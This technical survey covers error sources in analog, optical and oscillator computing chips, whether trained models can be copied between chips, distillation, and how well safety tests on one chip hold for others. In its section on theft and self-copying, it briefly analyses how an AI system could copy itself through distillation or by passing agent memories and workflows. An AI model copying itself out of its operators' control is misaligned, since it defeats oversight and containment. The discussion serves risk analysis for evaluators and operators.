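For resistive memory, *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model from an IBM simulation toolkit in which the average shift and the spread between cells both grow with the logarithm of time. *VeRA+* also adds a 5% variation between devices.

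Warming a cell by 10 °C can change its conductance substantially. The conductance of a fully disordered cell is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy that a charge needs to move through the material. Syed and colleagues measured an E of 0.29 electronvolts for the thin phase-change film, and about 0.10 on average in 27 cells with the carbon film. Warming from 25 to 35 °C would therefore raise conductance by about 44% without the carbon film and 13% with it. Crystalline material is less sensitive to temperature, so warming changes some weights more than others, and a single correction factor can't fully compensate.

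Read noise is the difference between one reading of a cell and the next. According to *Bayes2IMC*, it is smaller than programming noise. Much of the read noise is 1/f noise, which is stronger at low frequencies. Two readings taken in quick succession therefore agree more closely than two taken hours apart, and averaging readings taken close together removes only part of the noise.

The circuits around the cells also add errors. The converters at the ends of a crossbar's columns round their outputs, and they differ from one another in gain (how much the output rises with the input) and offset (the output for an input of zero). *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a digital circuit can correct gain and offset so that the rest of the system can treat all converters as identical.

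Voltage loss in the wires is harder to correct. When many cells draw current at once, the resistance of the wires reduces the voltage across each cell. This loss was the most important circuit error in Luquin and colleagues' simulations. The same weights and inputs always give the same loss, but it depends on all the inputs together, so no single number per column can correct it.

### Effective bits

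Engineers often express analog error as effective bits, meaning the precision of an ideal digital converter that would add the same amount of noise. Consider a weighted sum in which every weight has an independent relative error with standard deviation σ, and in which positive and negative terms are equally likely. On average, the power of the signal is the sum of the squared terms, and the power of the error is σ² times that sum. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and the number of effective bits b are then

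SNR = 1/σ²
b = ½ log₂(SNR/1.5)

where the 1.5 comes from the usual convention of testing a converter with a full-size sine wave. A larger layer doesn't improve the ratio, because signal and error grow together.

The flash cluster's errors of 15% give a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 44, or 2.4 effective bits. Errors of 3% would give an SNR of about 1,100, or 4.8 effective bits.

Joshi and colleagues' 3.8% error is a share of the full range. They clipped the weights of the network they programmed onto the chip at two standard deviations, so a typical weight was about half the maximum and its relative error was roughly 7.6%, or 3.4 bits. Syed and colleagues give 3 to 4 bits as normal for this kind of memory and measured more than 5 in their own small array (10 by 8 cells). By the formula above, 5 bits correspond to a relative error of about 2.5%.

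### Optical meshes

An optical mesh computes with phase differences, so many of its errors are errors in phase. Small variations in a waveguide's width change the speed of the light inside it and add an unintended phase shift. *Spatially resolving amplitude and phase of light* (2022) describes these shifts as random but fixed, so calibration can find them.

Design can reduce the differences between chips. *Fabrication-Robust Silicon Photonic Devices in Standard Sub-Micron Silicon-on-Insulator Processes* (2022) compares 14 devices with light guides of standard width to 14 with wider guides. The devices with wider guides varied almost ten times less in group index, a measure of how much a guide slows a pulse of light.

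Uneven beam splitters cause a different problem, because heaters can't fully correct for them. Suppose both splitters in an interferometer send 52% of the light one way and 48% the other. At the exit that should be dark, one wave arrives with an amplitude of 0.52 and the other with 0.48. Even if the waves are perfectly out of step, they leave an amplitude of 0.04, so a multiplier that should be zero can't go below 0.04.

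Heat shifts the phases further. *On-chip Optical Phase Monitoring in Multi-Transverse-Mode Integrated Silicon-based Optical Processors* (2022) calculates that warming a 100-micrometre phase shifter by one degree Celsius changes its phase by 4.2 degrees. If both arms of an interferometer warm equally, the changes cancel, so uneven heating causes most of the error. The heaters that set the phases contribute to this uneven heating because some of their heat reaches neighbouring light guides. This thermal crosstalk changes when an operator loads new settings, but repeats when the operator reloads the same ones.

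In *LCAP*, Gao and Zheng (2026) had to simulate chips to study many at once. They generated 110, each with a typical phase error of 0.03 to 0.07 radians, or about 2 to 4 degrees. Each heater also added 0.5% of its phase shift to its nearest neighbours, so a heater set to 180 degrees shifted each of them by 0.9 degrees. A quarter of the variance in the phase errors was the same on every chip. The rest differed between chips, mostly as smooth patterns across each chip. They describe this split as a modelling choice, so it isn't evidence of how much real chips have in common.

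### Oscillators

In an oscillator array, manufacturing errors can make an oscillator run faster or slower than intended, or make a coupling too strong or too weak. An error of the same size can be negligible in one part of a network and change the outcome in another. In the first section's example, where sin φ = (ω_2 − ω_1)/2K, a frequency difference of 1 and K = 1 gave a phase gap of 30 degrees. If K is 4% too strong, the gap only shrinks to 28.7 degrees. If the design instead calls for K = 0.51, with the same frequency difference, the pair only just locks, at 79 degrees. A coupling 4% too weak then lowers K to 0.49, and the pair never locks.

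A frequency error that all the oscillators share does no harm here, because only the differences between frequencies enter the equation. Much of the variation between chips may be of this harmless kind. *Statistic-Based Security Analysis of Ring Oscillator PUFs* (Wilde, Hiller and Pehl, 2019) analysed 512 ring oscillators (loops of logic gates that keep switching) on each of 193 reconfigurable digital chips. About 99% of the variance in frequency came from whole chips running fast or slow. Most of the rest was gradual change across a chip, and a small part was local and random.

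Security engineers use these oscillators, which weren't built to compute with one another, to identify chips by the pattern of small local differences. So even if the harmful part of the variation is small, it is specific to each chip.

There is little measured data on how much computing arrays of the same design differ from chip to chip. In *Highly Reproducible and CMOS-compatible VO2-based Oscillators for Brain-inspired Computing*, Maher, Bernini and colleagues (2024) connected up to seven oscillators made of vanadium dioxide, a material that switches abruptly between insulating and conducting. The switching voltage differed by up to 10% between devices, but a difference below 5% would be preferable for coupling them. Within one device, the amplitude varied by less than 3.5% over 250 cycles.

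Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics*, tested larger arrays on two chips of different designs, one with 66 working oscillators and the other with 49. They ran 250 optimisation problems on each chip, 100 times per problem, and the quality of the answers varied from run to run. Because they tested only one chip of each design, the results can't show how much two chips of the same design differ.

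A simulation without noise gives one answer to each problem, so Wang and colleagues added a random variation of 2% to the delay of every switching event in the couplings. This narrowed the gap between the simulated and measured distributions of results by 14% for the first chip and 28% for the second. In a separate circuit simulation, small permanent differences between transistors made the coupling delays vary by about 4%. *OIM* (2019) argues that variability in an oscillator, whatever its physical cause, essentially amounts to a change in natural frequency. That may be true of the oscillators, but Wang and colleagues' simulation suggests that the couplings between them vary too.

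### What the remedies leave behind

The basic remedy for programming noise is write-and-verify. The chip sends a pulse to a cell, reads the cell, and repeats with adjusted pulses until the value is close enough to the target. Read noise limits how close the value can get, since a chip can't correct an error it can't reliably measure. Syed and colleagues' quieter cells allowed a margin of 2%. In some crossbars, writing to one cell slightly disturbs others, and *4K-Memristor Analog-Grade Passive Crossbar Circuit* describes correcting this with several passes over the whole array. Write-and-verify reduces programming noise but doesn't make two chips identical, and rewriting a chip to cancel drift gives it a new set of random errors.

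Calibration measures errors and compensates for them. To correct drift, Joshi and colleagues read the total current from some of a crossbar's columns at a fixed voltage, compare it with the total just after programming, and rescale all the outputs by the ratio. This adds almost no overhead but corrects only the average drift. They also developed a finer method for networks that normalise each layer's outputs digitally. They run 2,600 training images through the chip and update the stored means and variances used in the normalisation. The weights stay unchanged, and individual cells can still be wrong.

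Calibrating an optical mesh means changing its phase settings step by step and inferring the hidden phase shifts from the light at the outputs. *Hardware error correction for programmable photonics* (2021) reports that earlier error-correction methods are slow and can scale poorly to large circuits. Keeping the calibration valid also takes effort. The 8-channel mesh in *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026), for example, sits in an enclosure with active temperature control. Some error also remains after correction. *Asymptotically Fault-Tolerant Programmable Photonics* (2021) analyses an interferometer design that tolerates splitter errors well if all the splitters have the same error, and finds that small differences between them still limit the accuracy of very large meshes.

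Differences between oscillators are simpler to handle. *OIM* suggests tuning the oscillators' frequencies before each run, or strengthening the couplings. In the two-oscillator equation, doubling the coupling strength K halves sin φ, so an unwanted frequency difference has about half the effect.

Error-aware training makes the network more tolerant of errors but doesn't make chips more alike. Joshi and colleagues add random noise to the weights each time the network processes a training example, with a standard deviation of 3.8% of the largest weight in the layer. They then apply the training corrections to the weights without the noise. The amount of noise doesn't have to match the hardware exactly. Luquin and colleagues found that this kind of training works less well for voltage loss in the wires, because that error depends on the inputs and doesn't resemble random noise.

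The last remedy is to split a weight over several cells. Averaging four cells with independent errors halves the error. Giving the cells different importance is more efficient. If the first cell misses its target by 4% of the range, a second cell that counts for a twentieth as much can correct the miss, and a 4% error in the second cell then leaves an error of only 0.2%. The right value for the second cell depends on the error in the first, so it differs from chip to chip. Joshi and colleagues note that using several devices per weight takes more area, energy and supporting circuitry. For example, *Continuous-time nonlinear closed-loop in-memory computing* (2026) characterises 4,096 memory cells, each of which needs five low-variation resistors and 40 transistors.

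## Can a trained model still be copied exactly?

An operator can still copy a weight file bit for bit, but two analog chips loaded with the same weights end up slightly different. Whether a trained model can be copied exactly therefore depends on what the copy has to preserve. It may be enough to copy the numbers stored in the file. A stricter copy would reproduce the physical state of every memory cell, phase shifter or oscillator. A copy of the behaviour only has to give the same answers, and may contain quite different numbers.

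On a GPU, copying the file also copies the other two, apart from small rounding differences. On non-digital hardware, copying the file doesn't guarantee copying the other two, and the steps from A to D differ in what they preserve.

| Step | Copying the file | Copying the physical state | Copying the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one master copy for all chips | Exact | Approximate, because writing adds errors | Close, if the network tolerates those errors |
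| B: master copy plus corrections for each chip | Exact, but a new chip needs its own corrections | Approximate, and different on purpose | Close, often closer than at A |
| C: trained in place | Exact if the device uses digital settings, otherwise a noisy readout | Approximate, and of little use on a device with other flaws | Anything from nearly intact to useless, depending on the training method |
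| D: goes on learning in use | A snapshot that soon goes out of date | Approximate, and only for one moment | Copies diverge as each one learns |

### Ordinary files for unusual machines

Un-0 and Z1T were both designed for hardware that is not yet in use, but they have ordinary weight files. Unconventional, Inc.'s *Un-0* page offers two trained versions for download, one for each of two image collections. Extropic has published the Z1T weights along with its training recipes for sparse models. In mlx-community's conversion of Z1T, rounding changed the scores for possible next tokens by up to 0.014 but didn't change the model's first choice. Anyone with one of these files can keep running the model on a GPU, even if a future chip also loads it.

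In *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the same 12,348 weights, without retuning, on three kinds of physical device: an optical crystal, a radio-frequency mixer and a chip that carries sound waves. All three respond to the square of their input, so waves at two frequencies produce a new wave at the sum of those frequencies, with a strength proportional to the product of the original waves' strengths. The team gave each pixel and each weight its own frequency and read the results at the sums. The optical device sorted pictures of clothing and bags into four classes with 97.6% accuracy, the mixer with 98.4% and the sound-wave chip with 98.2%. The mixer's results matched a digital calculation on all 500 test images, and the optical device's matched on 497.

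However, these devices don't store the weights. A signal generator sends the weights in along with each image, so variation between memory cells doesn't arise. When the hardware has to embody the weights, some connections match their simulated versions much less closely than others. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) compares about 35,000 simulated connections with the ones the hardware produced. Half had a mean squared error of at most 1.58 × 10⁻⁶, but a tenth had errors at least 50 times as large.

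In some proposed machines, the physical shape of the device would serve as the model's weights. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building large models as fixed hardware and using machine learning to design that hardware directly. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) describes how software already works out the geometry of smaller wave devices this way. The design file for such a machine could be copied exactly, but a thief would need a factory to build the device or enough computing power to simulate it.

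### Hinton's argument for mortal computation

Copying a file of learned values is not enough to copy a model if those values are useful only on one device. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a 2022 paper by AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, describes how this can happen when learning exploits unknown properties of the device, such as irregular wiring. Hinton calls this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware", as quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024).

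Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing so that the same program runs identically on every machine. That made sense when people had to tell computers exactly what to do. A machine that learns could instead use imperfect, very low-power analog parts, provided its learning method doesn't need an accurate model of them. Its software would then no longer be separate from its hardware, so its knowledge would be lost when the device failed, unless a younger device had learned to mimic its outputs. Hinton calls this process slow and painful.

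Digital models can share knowledge much faster because thousands of copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. Averaging works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. If two devices have each adapted to their own flaws, an average of their settings may suit neither. In a 2025 talk summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said that averaging weight changes makes digital models millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, and that these models can survive the total destruction of their hardware if someone has stored the weights.

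Hinton concludes in his 2023 abstract that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than mortal machines are, partly because backpropagation scales better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

The argument's scope depends on what "unknown properties" means, and Kleiner distinguishes two readings. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. On the second, it goes beyond what conventional digital computation can do. On the first reading, mortality is a matter of degree, because anyone who measures the device better can transfer more of what it has learned to another device. The experiments so far are relevant only to this reading.

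### Does in-place training leave a record?

The most ambitious current designs for in-place training keep much of the work digital. In *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026), analog crossbars do the large multiplications in both the forward and backward passes, while a digital processor calculates how each weight should change. This calculation needs digital precision partly because corrections from different examples often nearly cancel, as when +10.0 and −9.9 leave 0.1. A digital buffer adds up small corrections until they reach the smallest step a memory cell can make, and the controller then sends the cell a pulse.

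This doesn't create a digital master copy, because the buffer holds only the leftovers and the controller never checks how far each pulse moved the cell. If upward pulses move a cell by 1.1 units and downward pulses by 0.9, then after 100 of each, the logged commands add up to zero, but the cell has moved up by 20 units. Training still works because the next round of corrections starts from the cell's real value.

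An operator who wants a record of the weights can apply a voltage to one input wire of the crossbar at a time, so that each output current measures a single weight. An array with 1,000 inputs requires 1,000 readings. The converters and read noise limit the precision of the resulting file.

Other designs leave less digital data to copy. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes a method that stores the leftover corrections in extra analog arrays, which cuts digital storage by up to two orders of magnitude. Some optical systems leave more. *Training hybrid neural networks with multimode optical nonlinearities using digital twins* describes a method that updates a software model of the optical part, called a digital twin, throughout training. Someone who took the twin and the learned weights could run an approximation of the whole network on a GPU,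 though a twin built to guide training may be less accurate on other inputs.

Fine-tuning a model directly on an analog device is an intermediate case that may become common. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) simulates transferring a digitally trained model to the device, with some random error, and continuing to train it there. Only what the model learns after the transfer is specific to that device. The original digital file can still be copied exactly, so a thief who takes it gets the model as it was before fine-tuning.

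No large mortal model exists yet. According to Wu and colleagues, most studies of in-place analog training use networks with at most a few million parameters. Their largest network has 123.6 million parameters, but it was simulated, and it still performed worse than the same model trained digitally.

### Moving learned settings to another chip

Early results on transferring trained weights between chips were discouraging. In *Training Passive Photonic Reservoirs with Integrated Optical Readout*, Freiberger, Katumba and colleagues (2018) simulated a fixed network of 16 optical nodes whose outputs are combined with trained weights to detect the pattern 101 in a stream of random bits. The error rate was below 0.1% on the chip for which the team had calculated the weights. It rose to 50.6% when they shifted the phase in each light guide by a random amount of up to 18 degrees, which they describe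 as well below manufacturing tolerances. A device that always answered "no" would have had an error rate of 12.5%, since the pattern occurs at one position in eight.

Settings tuned to one chip can cause larger errors on another chip than uncorrected settings would. Suppose a component should pass a signal through unchanged, but strengthens it by 5% on the first chip and weakens it by 5% on the second. Training on the first chip compensates by lowering the setting from 1 to 0.952. On the second chip, that setting gives 0.952 × 0.95 = 0.904, an error of almost 10%, compared with 5% without any correction.

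Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derive the general rule for small manufacturing errors. Let L_0 be the average squared error of uncorrected settings, and f the share of it that training on one chip can remove. Then

L_own ≈ (1 − f) L_0
L_other ≈ (1 + f) L_0

On average, training adds as much squared error to every other chip as it removes from the chip it runs on. With a perfect fit (f = 1), the squared error on the other chips doubles.

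As a remedy, Bashir and colleagues tested training one shared set of parameters for the whole population of chips. At every training step, their program generates typically 16 virtual chips with random manufacturing errors and adjusts the shared parameters to reduce the average error. They then tested the result on 1,000 simulated chips not used in training. For a CNOT gate, a basic operation of quantum computing, the average infidelity (zero is perfect) was 0.191 with parameters fitted to a single chip and 0.027 with the shared ones. The method needs a realistic model of how chips vary, and its advantage shrank when the model assumed the wrong correlations between errors.

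They also trained the simulated chips to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones. Up to moderate levels of variation between chips, even parameters fitted to a single chip were more than 99.5% accurate on other chips, although those chips transformed the light differently. Because the task has only two possible answers, the optical signals can change a good deal without changing the answer. Accuracy on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that two chips compute the same thing.

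Training on just one physical device can produce portable settings too. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training*, look for settings where small changes hardly matter. They minimise

L + α‖∂L/∂Θ‖

where L is the network's error, Θ its physical settings and α a constant. The second term penalises settings at which a slight shift would raise the error steeply. In simulations of a 64-channel optical mesh, an established in-place method reached 94.6% accuracy at recognising digits on its own chip but only 58.6% on chips with different errors. With the penalty, settings trained in place still reached 95.2% on other chips. So a device at step C need not hold a mortal model. Whether it does depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

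An experiment by Xu and colleagues on a physical chip supports part of this. They measured how one microring responds to electric current and assumed that the other rings behave identically, which they don't. The chip scored 80% on handwritten digits with settings calculated in the usual way and 97% with settings calculated using the penalty, close to the ideal 98%.

Exact transfer is also possible on paper. In Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly (2022), in *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware*, the flaws are uneven beam splitters. If α and β are the errors of an interferometer's two splitters, expressed as angles, the interferometer can reproduce an ideal one only if the ideal phase setting θ satisfies

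2|α + β| ≤ θ ≤ π − 2|α − β|

The method trains the model on an imaginary chip that is worse than any real one. If no splitter error exceeds ε, the imaginary chip has α = 2ε and β = 0 everywhere. This restricts θ to the range from 4ε to π − 4ε, and every real chip can reach this whole range. For splitters that are off by 2 percentage points, the range is about 4.6 to 175.4 degrees. Software can then translate the trained matrices to any calibrated chip. The translation is mathematically exact for splitter errors, but Vadlamani and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and a real chip would still have noise and rounding errors.

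Gao and Zheng reduce the calibration to a few measurements. They used 80 of their 110 simulated chips to learn a shared correction, which raised average accuracy on the other 30 from 80.4% to 92.7%. They then sent 32 fixed test inputs through each of those 30 chips, and software used the outputs to estimate a further correction for that chip. This second correction improved 27 of the 30 chips and raised the average to 93.4%. The worst chip went from 60.2% with no correction to 90.5% with both. Most of the phase errors differed from chip to chip, so the shared correction probably works mainly by making the network tolerant of errors.

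A training procedure may transfer between chips even when the trained settings don't. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) reports a test in which three physical chips learned to play a game. Each chip learned from scratch with its own set of parameters for controlling learning, and again with the sets from the other two chips. Results were similar in all nine combinations. A replacement chip could do the same job, but only after its own 50,000 rounds of learning.

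### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can run on entirely different hardware, so the method works at every step from A to D. Lyu et al. (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, explain that the student ideally learns from the teacher's scores for all possible answers. If the scores are z_1, z_2 and so on, the probabilities that the student learns to match are

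p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, evens them out. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2. The second set shows the student more clearly which wrong answers the teacher considers almost right.

A model's outputs carry much less information than its weights. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 128 billion bits. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities conveys at most about 16.6 bits, so a student trained only on the chosen tokens would need at least 7.7 billion of them to receive that many bits. Real text is predictable, so each token conveys less. But a student can be useful without receiving every bit of the teacher's weights, especially if it is already capable and has to learn only what the teacher does better.

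The student will also fail to copy any behavior that the training questions don't trigger. If a teacher misbehaves on one question in a million, a random set of 100,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing none that trigger the misbehavior.

### Theft, spread and self-copying

At steps A and B, analog hardware offers little protection against theft. The developer still has a master copy, and a thief who copies it can usually run it on GPUs. At step C, a stolen list of settings may be nearly useless without the device it came from. The thief would have to take the device, which the owner would notice. But flash and phase-change cells keep their values without power, so a stolen chip may contain a working model.

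Distillation removes much of this protection if outsiders can query the model. As Lyu et al. point out, distillation can replicate a proprietary model's behavior without exposing the model's parameters. Limiting the number of queries, or how much users can see of the model's scoring, would then protect the model more than the chip's physics would.

The same is true of uncontrolled spread. Once someone publishes a weight file, nobody can recall it, whereas a mortal model spreads only as fast as people can train new devices. But if the first student is digital, people can copy it like any other file. In-place training then delays the spread by the time it takes to distil that student, which may be weaker than its teacher.

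An AI system that tried to copy itself to another computer would face similar obstacles. It would have no portable weight file to send, so it would have to generate a lot of training data and find the computing power to train a student model, which would give the operator more time to notice. It's also unclear whether the student would share the original's aims. However, an agent depends on more than its weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also counts memories, plans, code and the workflows that direct an agent's actions as knowledge that one agent can pass to another. These are normally digital files that a different model could use immediately.

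### Outside access, rollback and evidence

The obstacles that slow a thief also slow an outside evaluator. At step A the developer can send the evaluator the file, and at step B the evaluator also has to calibrate a chip. At step C the evaluator may need access to the original device, which can't do its normal work during the tests. At step D the test questions may also change the model. Testing takes longer without copies. If each device answers one question per second, a million questions take 11.6 days on one device and less than three hours on 100.

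A distilled student is a poor substitute for the original model in testing, because evaluators are often looking for rare failures, and distillation is most likely to leave those out. A student that is almost as good as the teacher can still be enough for a thief.

Rolling back to an earlier version is simple at step A, where the operator reloads the old file and accepts a new set of small writing errors. A device at step C can reload its own old settings, as long as its flaws haven't changed since. At step D, someone must have read out the cells beforehand, and writing the values back adds programming noise, which would hide any learned adjustment much smaller than the noise. If the device is destroyed, a student model distilled from it earlier may be the only backup.

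Investigators of an incident would normally want to preserve the model as it was and give it the same input again. A device that keeps learning will have changed by the time they arrive, and their questions can change it further. Distilling it then would record only its current behaviour on the questions they think to ask. Regular snapshots and a log of all inputs would help, but the operator has to start keeping them before an incident happens.

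A hash can still identify a master copy, but it can't confirm what an analog chip contains, because two readouts of the same chip will differ. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. Even if 99.9% of a million weights come out the same both times, about 1,000 won't, and the hashes won't match. An inspector could instead accept any readout close enough to a recorded one, but a deliberate change within the permitted range would also pass.

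Lyu et al. propose using a chip's physical fingerprint to trace distilled models back to a particular device. Manufacturing differences make these fingerprints hard to forge. They identify the device rather than the model on it, so a chip at step D would keep the same fingerprint even as its model changed.

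## Does a test on one chip hold for other chips, and for how long?

A safety test on one analog chip is good evidence about other chips of the same design only if their behaviour differs little. The result can also go out of date, because the chip's stored weights drift. GPU results vary too, but usually by less, and engineers can remove the variation.

### How repeatable digital tests are

A language model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even with all deliberate randomness switched off, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

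A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds the pieces in parallel. The split depends on the batch size, which is how much work from different users the GPU processes together. According to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, nearly all language model services can give different outputs for the same input mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. *DiFR* (2025) reports that in mixture-of-experts models, other users' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

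These small differences matter when two possible next tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one run that chose "know" and another that chose "have". In the second run, the two words had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. One different token can change the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again under a realistic load. The two versions of an answer commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had little in common.

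Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size to measure the effect on test scores. One small reasoning model's scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems. On the larger MATH500 test, it was about 1 point. When the GPUs calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and to 0.12 points on MATH500.

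Another solution is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published software for this in 2025, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on it. This approach can be much slower. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server with 11 simultaneous requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer. Their method generates tokens the fast way, recalculates them in a fixed order, and goes back if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

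Exact repeatability still requires the same model, software and type of device, as *DiFR* points out. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the answer, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) rejects deterministic inference as a goal, and evaluators don't necessarily need it. If there is enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test several times with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars.

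### What changes when the difference is in the chip

GPUs running the same model have identical weights, so fixing the order of the additions can make their answers agree. Analog chips loaded from the same file end up with different weights, and no software setting makes them identical. Their weight errors are also larger than GPU rounding errors. The 16-bit format that Yuan and colleagues found least repeatable stores seven fraction bits, so it rounds a number by at most about 0.4%, while a typical weight error on the flash cluster described earlier is 15%.

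Running the test again on the same chip reveals little about this problem. A chip's score can be written as

score = μ + c + e

where μ is the average for all chips of the design, c is this chip's lasting deviation from that average, and e is the luck of the particular questions and run. More questions and more runs reduce e but not c. Because programming errors last until the next write, a chip can give nearly the same score ten times in a row and still be unrepresentative.

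Some designs also add errors that change from one conversation to the next. A language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, called the KV cache, which its attention steps reuse. If analog cells hold this cache, the chip has to write new values during each conversation, and each write brings new errors. Feng and colleagues simulated analog KV caches for nine language models and found that average perplexity rose from 11.06 to 33.91. It fell back to 11.95 when digital memory held the cache for the first 8 tokens and the most recent 120. Even one such chip may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator needs both repeated runs and several chips.

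### Language models on the flash cluster

The November 2026 flash-cluster study shows how much accuracy a large language model can lose when it moves to analog hardware without adaptation. Feng and colleagues compared Llama-3 with the diffusion model LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. They ran LLaDA with different numbers of refinement rounds.

| Model | Correct on digital hardware | Correct on the cluster | Loss in points |
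|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 74.8% | 51.2% | 23.6 |
| LLaDA 8B, 64 rounds | 38.1% | 22.7% | 15.4 |
| LLaDA 8B, 128 rounds | 64.2% | 50.3% | 13.9 |
| LLaDA 8B, 256 rounds | 70.2% | 62.8% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA 8B, 512 rounds | 74.1% | 71.2% | 2.9 |

Llama-3 did better than the 256-round version of LLaDA on digital hardware but much worse on the cluster, so a test on digital hardware can rank two models in the wrong order for analog use.

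The team also simulated the errors on GPUs, with

θ' = θ(1 + σZ)

where θ is the intended weight, θ' the weight the chip ends up with, Z a random number from a standard bell curve, and σ the noise level. At σ = 0.15, a weight of 2 typically ends up between 1.7 and 2.3. The main GSM8K simulation covered seven noise levels with three fixed sets of errors each. In a wider comparison on eight tests, two models that write token by token lost their lead over two diffusion models at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.3 they were behind by 20 to 45 points.

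Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to when each model commits to a token. Llama-3 can't revise a token once it has written it, so an early mistake distorts everything that follows. LLaDA first fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence and leaves the rest until it has more context.

The researchers also tested whether errors averaging out over LLaDA's many rounds could explain the result. Drawing new random errors for every round gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same errors throughout, so averaging isn't enough to explain it. They then forced small diffusion models to commit to a token either at once or eight rounds later. In the 45-million-parameter model, committing later reduced the mismatch in the following text from 0.835 to 0.265. They conclude that timing plays a role, but not that it is the only cause.

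The comparison between Llama-3 and LLaDA is confounded because the two models were trained differently and received different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Smaller models with matched training showed a slight difference in the same direction. At 125 million parameters, the cluster raised the token-by-token model's prediction error by 0.75% and the diffusion model's by 0.19%.

The measurements also come from a hybrid system, in which the analog chips did only the multiplications by weight matrices. A machine with more analog parts could lower a model's score further. The study is strong evidence that moving to analog hardware can change a model's score, but it gives only one cluster score per model, so it doesn't show whether the model would also score 51% on a second cluster.

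### How much of the loss can be recovered

Developers can recover most of the lost accuracy, at least in simulation. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained two open language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Each original model generated up to 20 billion tokens of text. The team then distilled the original into a copy on that text, adding random errors to the copy's weights with a standard deviation of 2 to 3% of the largest weight in each column. The retraining used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training. With realistic hardware noise, the retrained models did about as well as digital models with 4-bit weights.

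Büchel and colleagues also found that training a model for low-precision digital chips doesn't prepare it for analog noise. Digital rounding produces the same errors every time, and the model adapts to them. A 4-bit digital version of a model is therefore a poor stand-in for an analog chip in a safety test.

In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (November 2026), Karfakis and Gupta simulated the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 running on resistive memory that had been programmed one day earlier. The model's average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, which is close to guessing. With their method, which needs no retraining, it scored 72.2%.

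The method deals with a scaling problem. An array has to fit its largest weight into the range of its cells, which squeezes all the other weights into a small part of that range, where errors matter more. Karfakis and Gupta spread the large values out before programming the chip. For a layer that computes Wx, they use

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ)(R_in x') + Wμ

where μ is the average input, x' is the input minus that average, and the R's are rotations, which mix values without changing their total power. For example, a rotation can turn the four values 8, 0, 0, 0 into four values of size 4. The total power is still 64, but the largest value is only half as big. The chip stores the rotated weights, and digital circuits undo the output rotation afterwards. Without hardware errors, the result would be exactly the same as before. The extra steps add less than 1% to the number of operations.

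Karfakis and Gupta also repeated Büchel and colleagues' tests with both models:

| Model | No adaptation | Retrained | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% ± 0.9 | 79.7% | 78.4% ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% ± 1.6 | 45.5% | 42.8% ± 1.5 |

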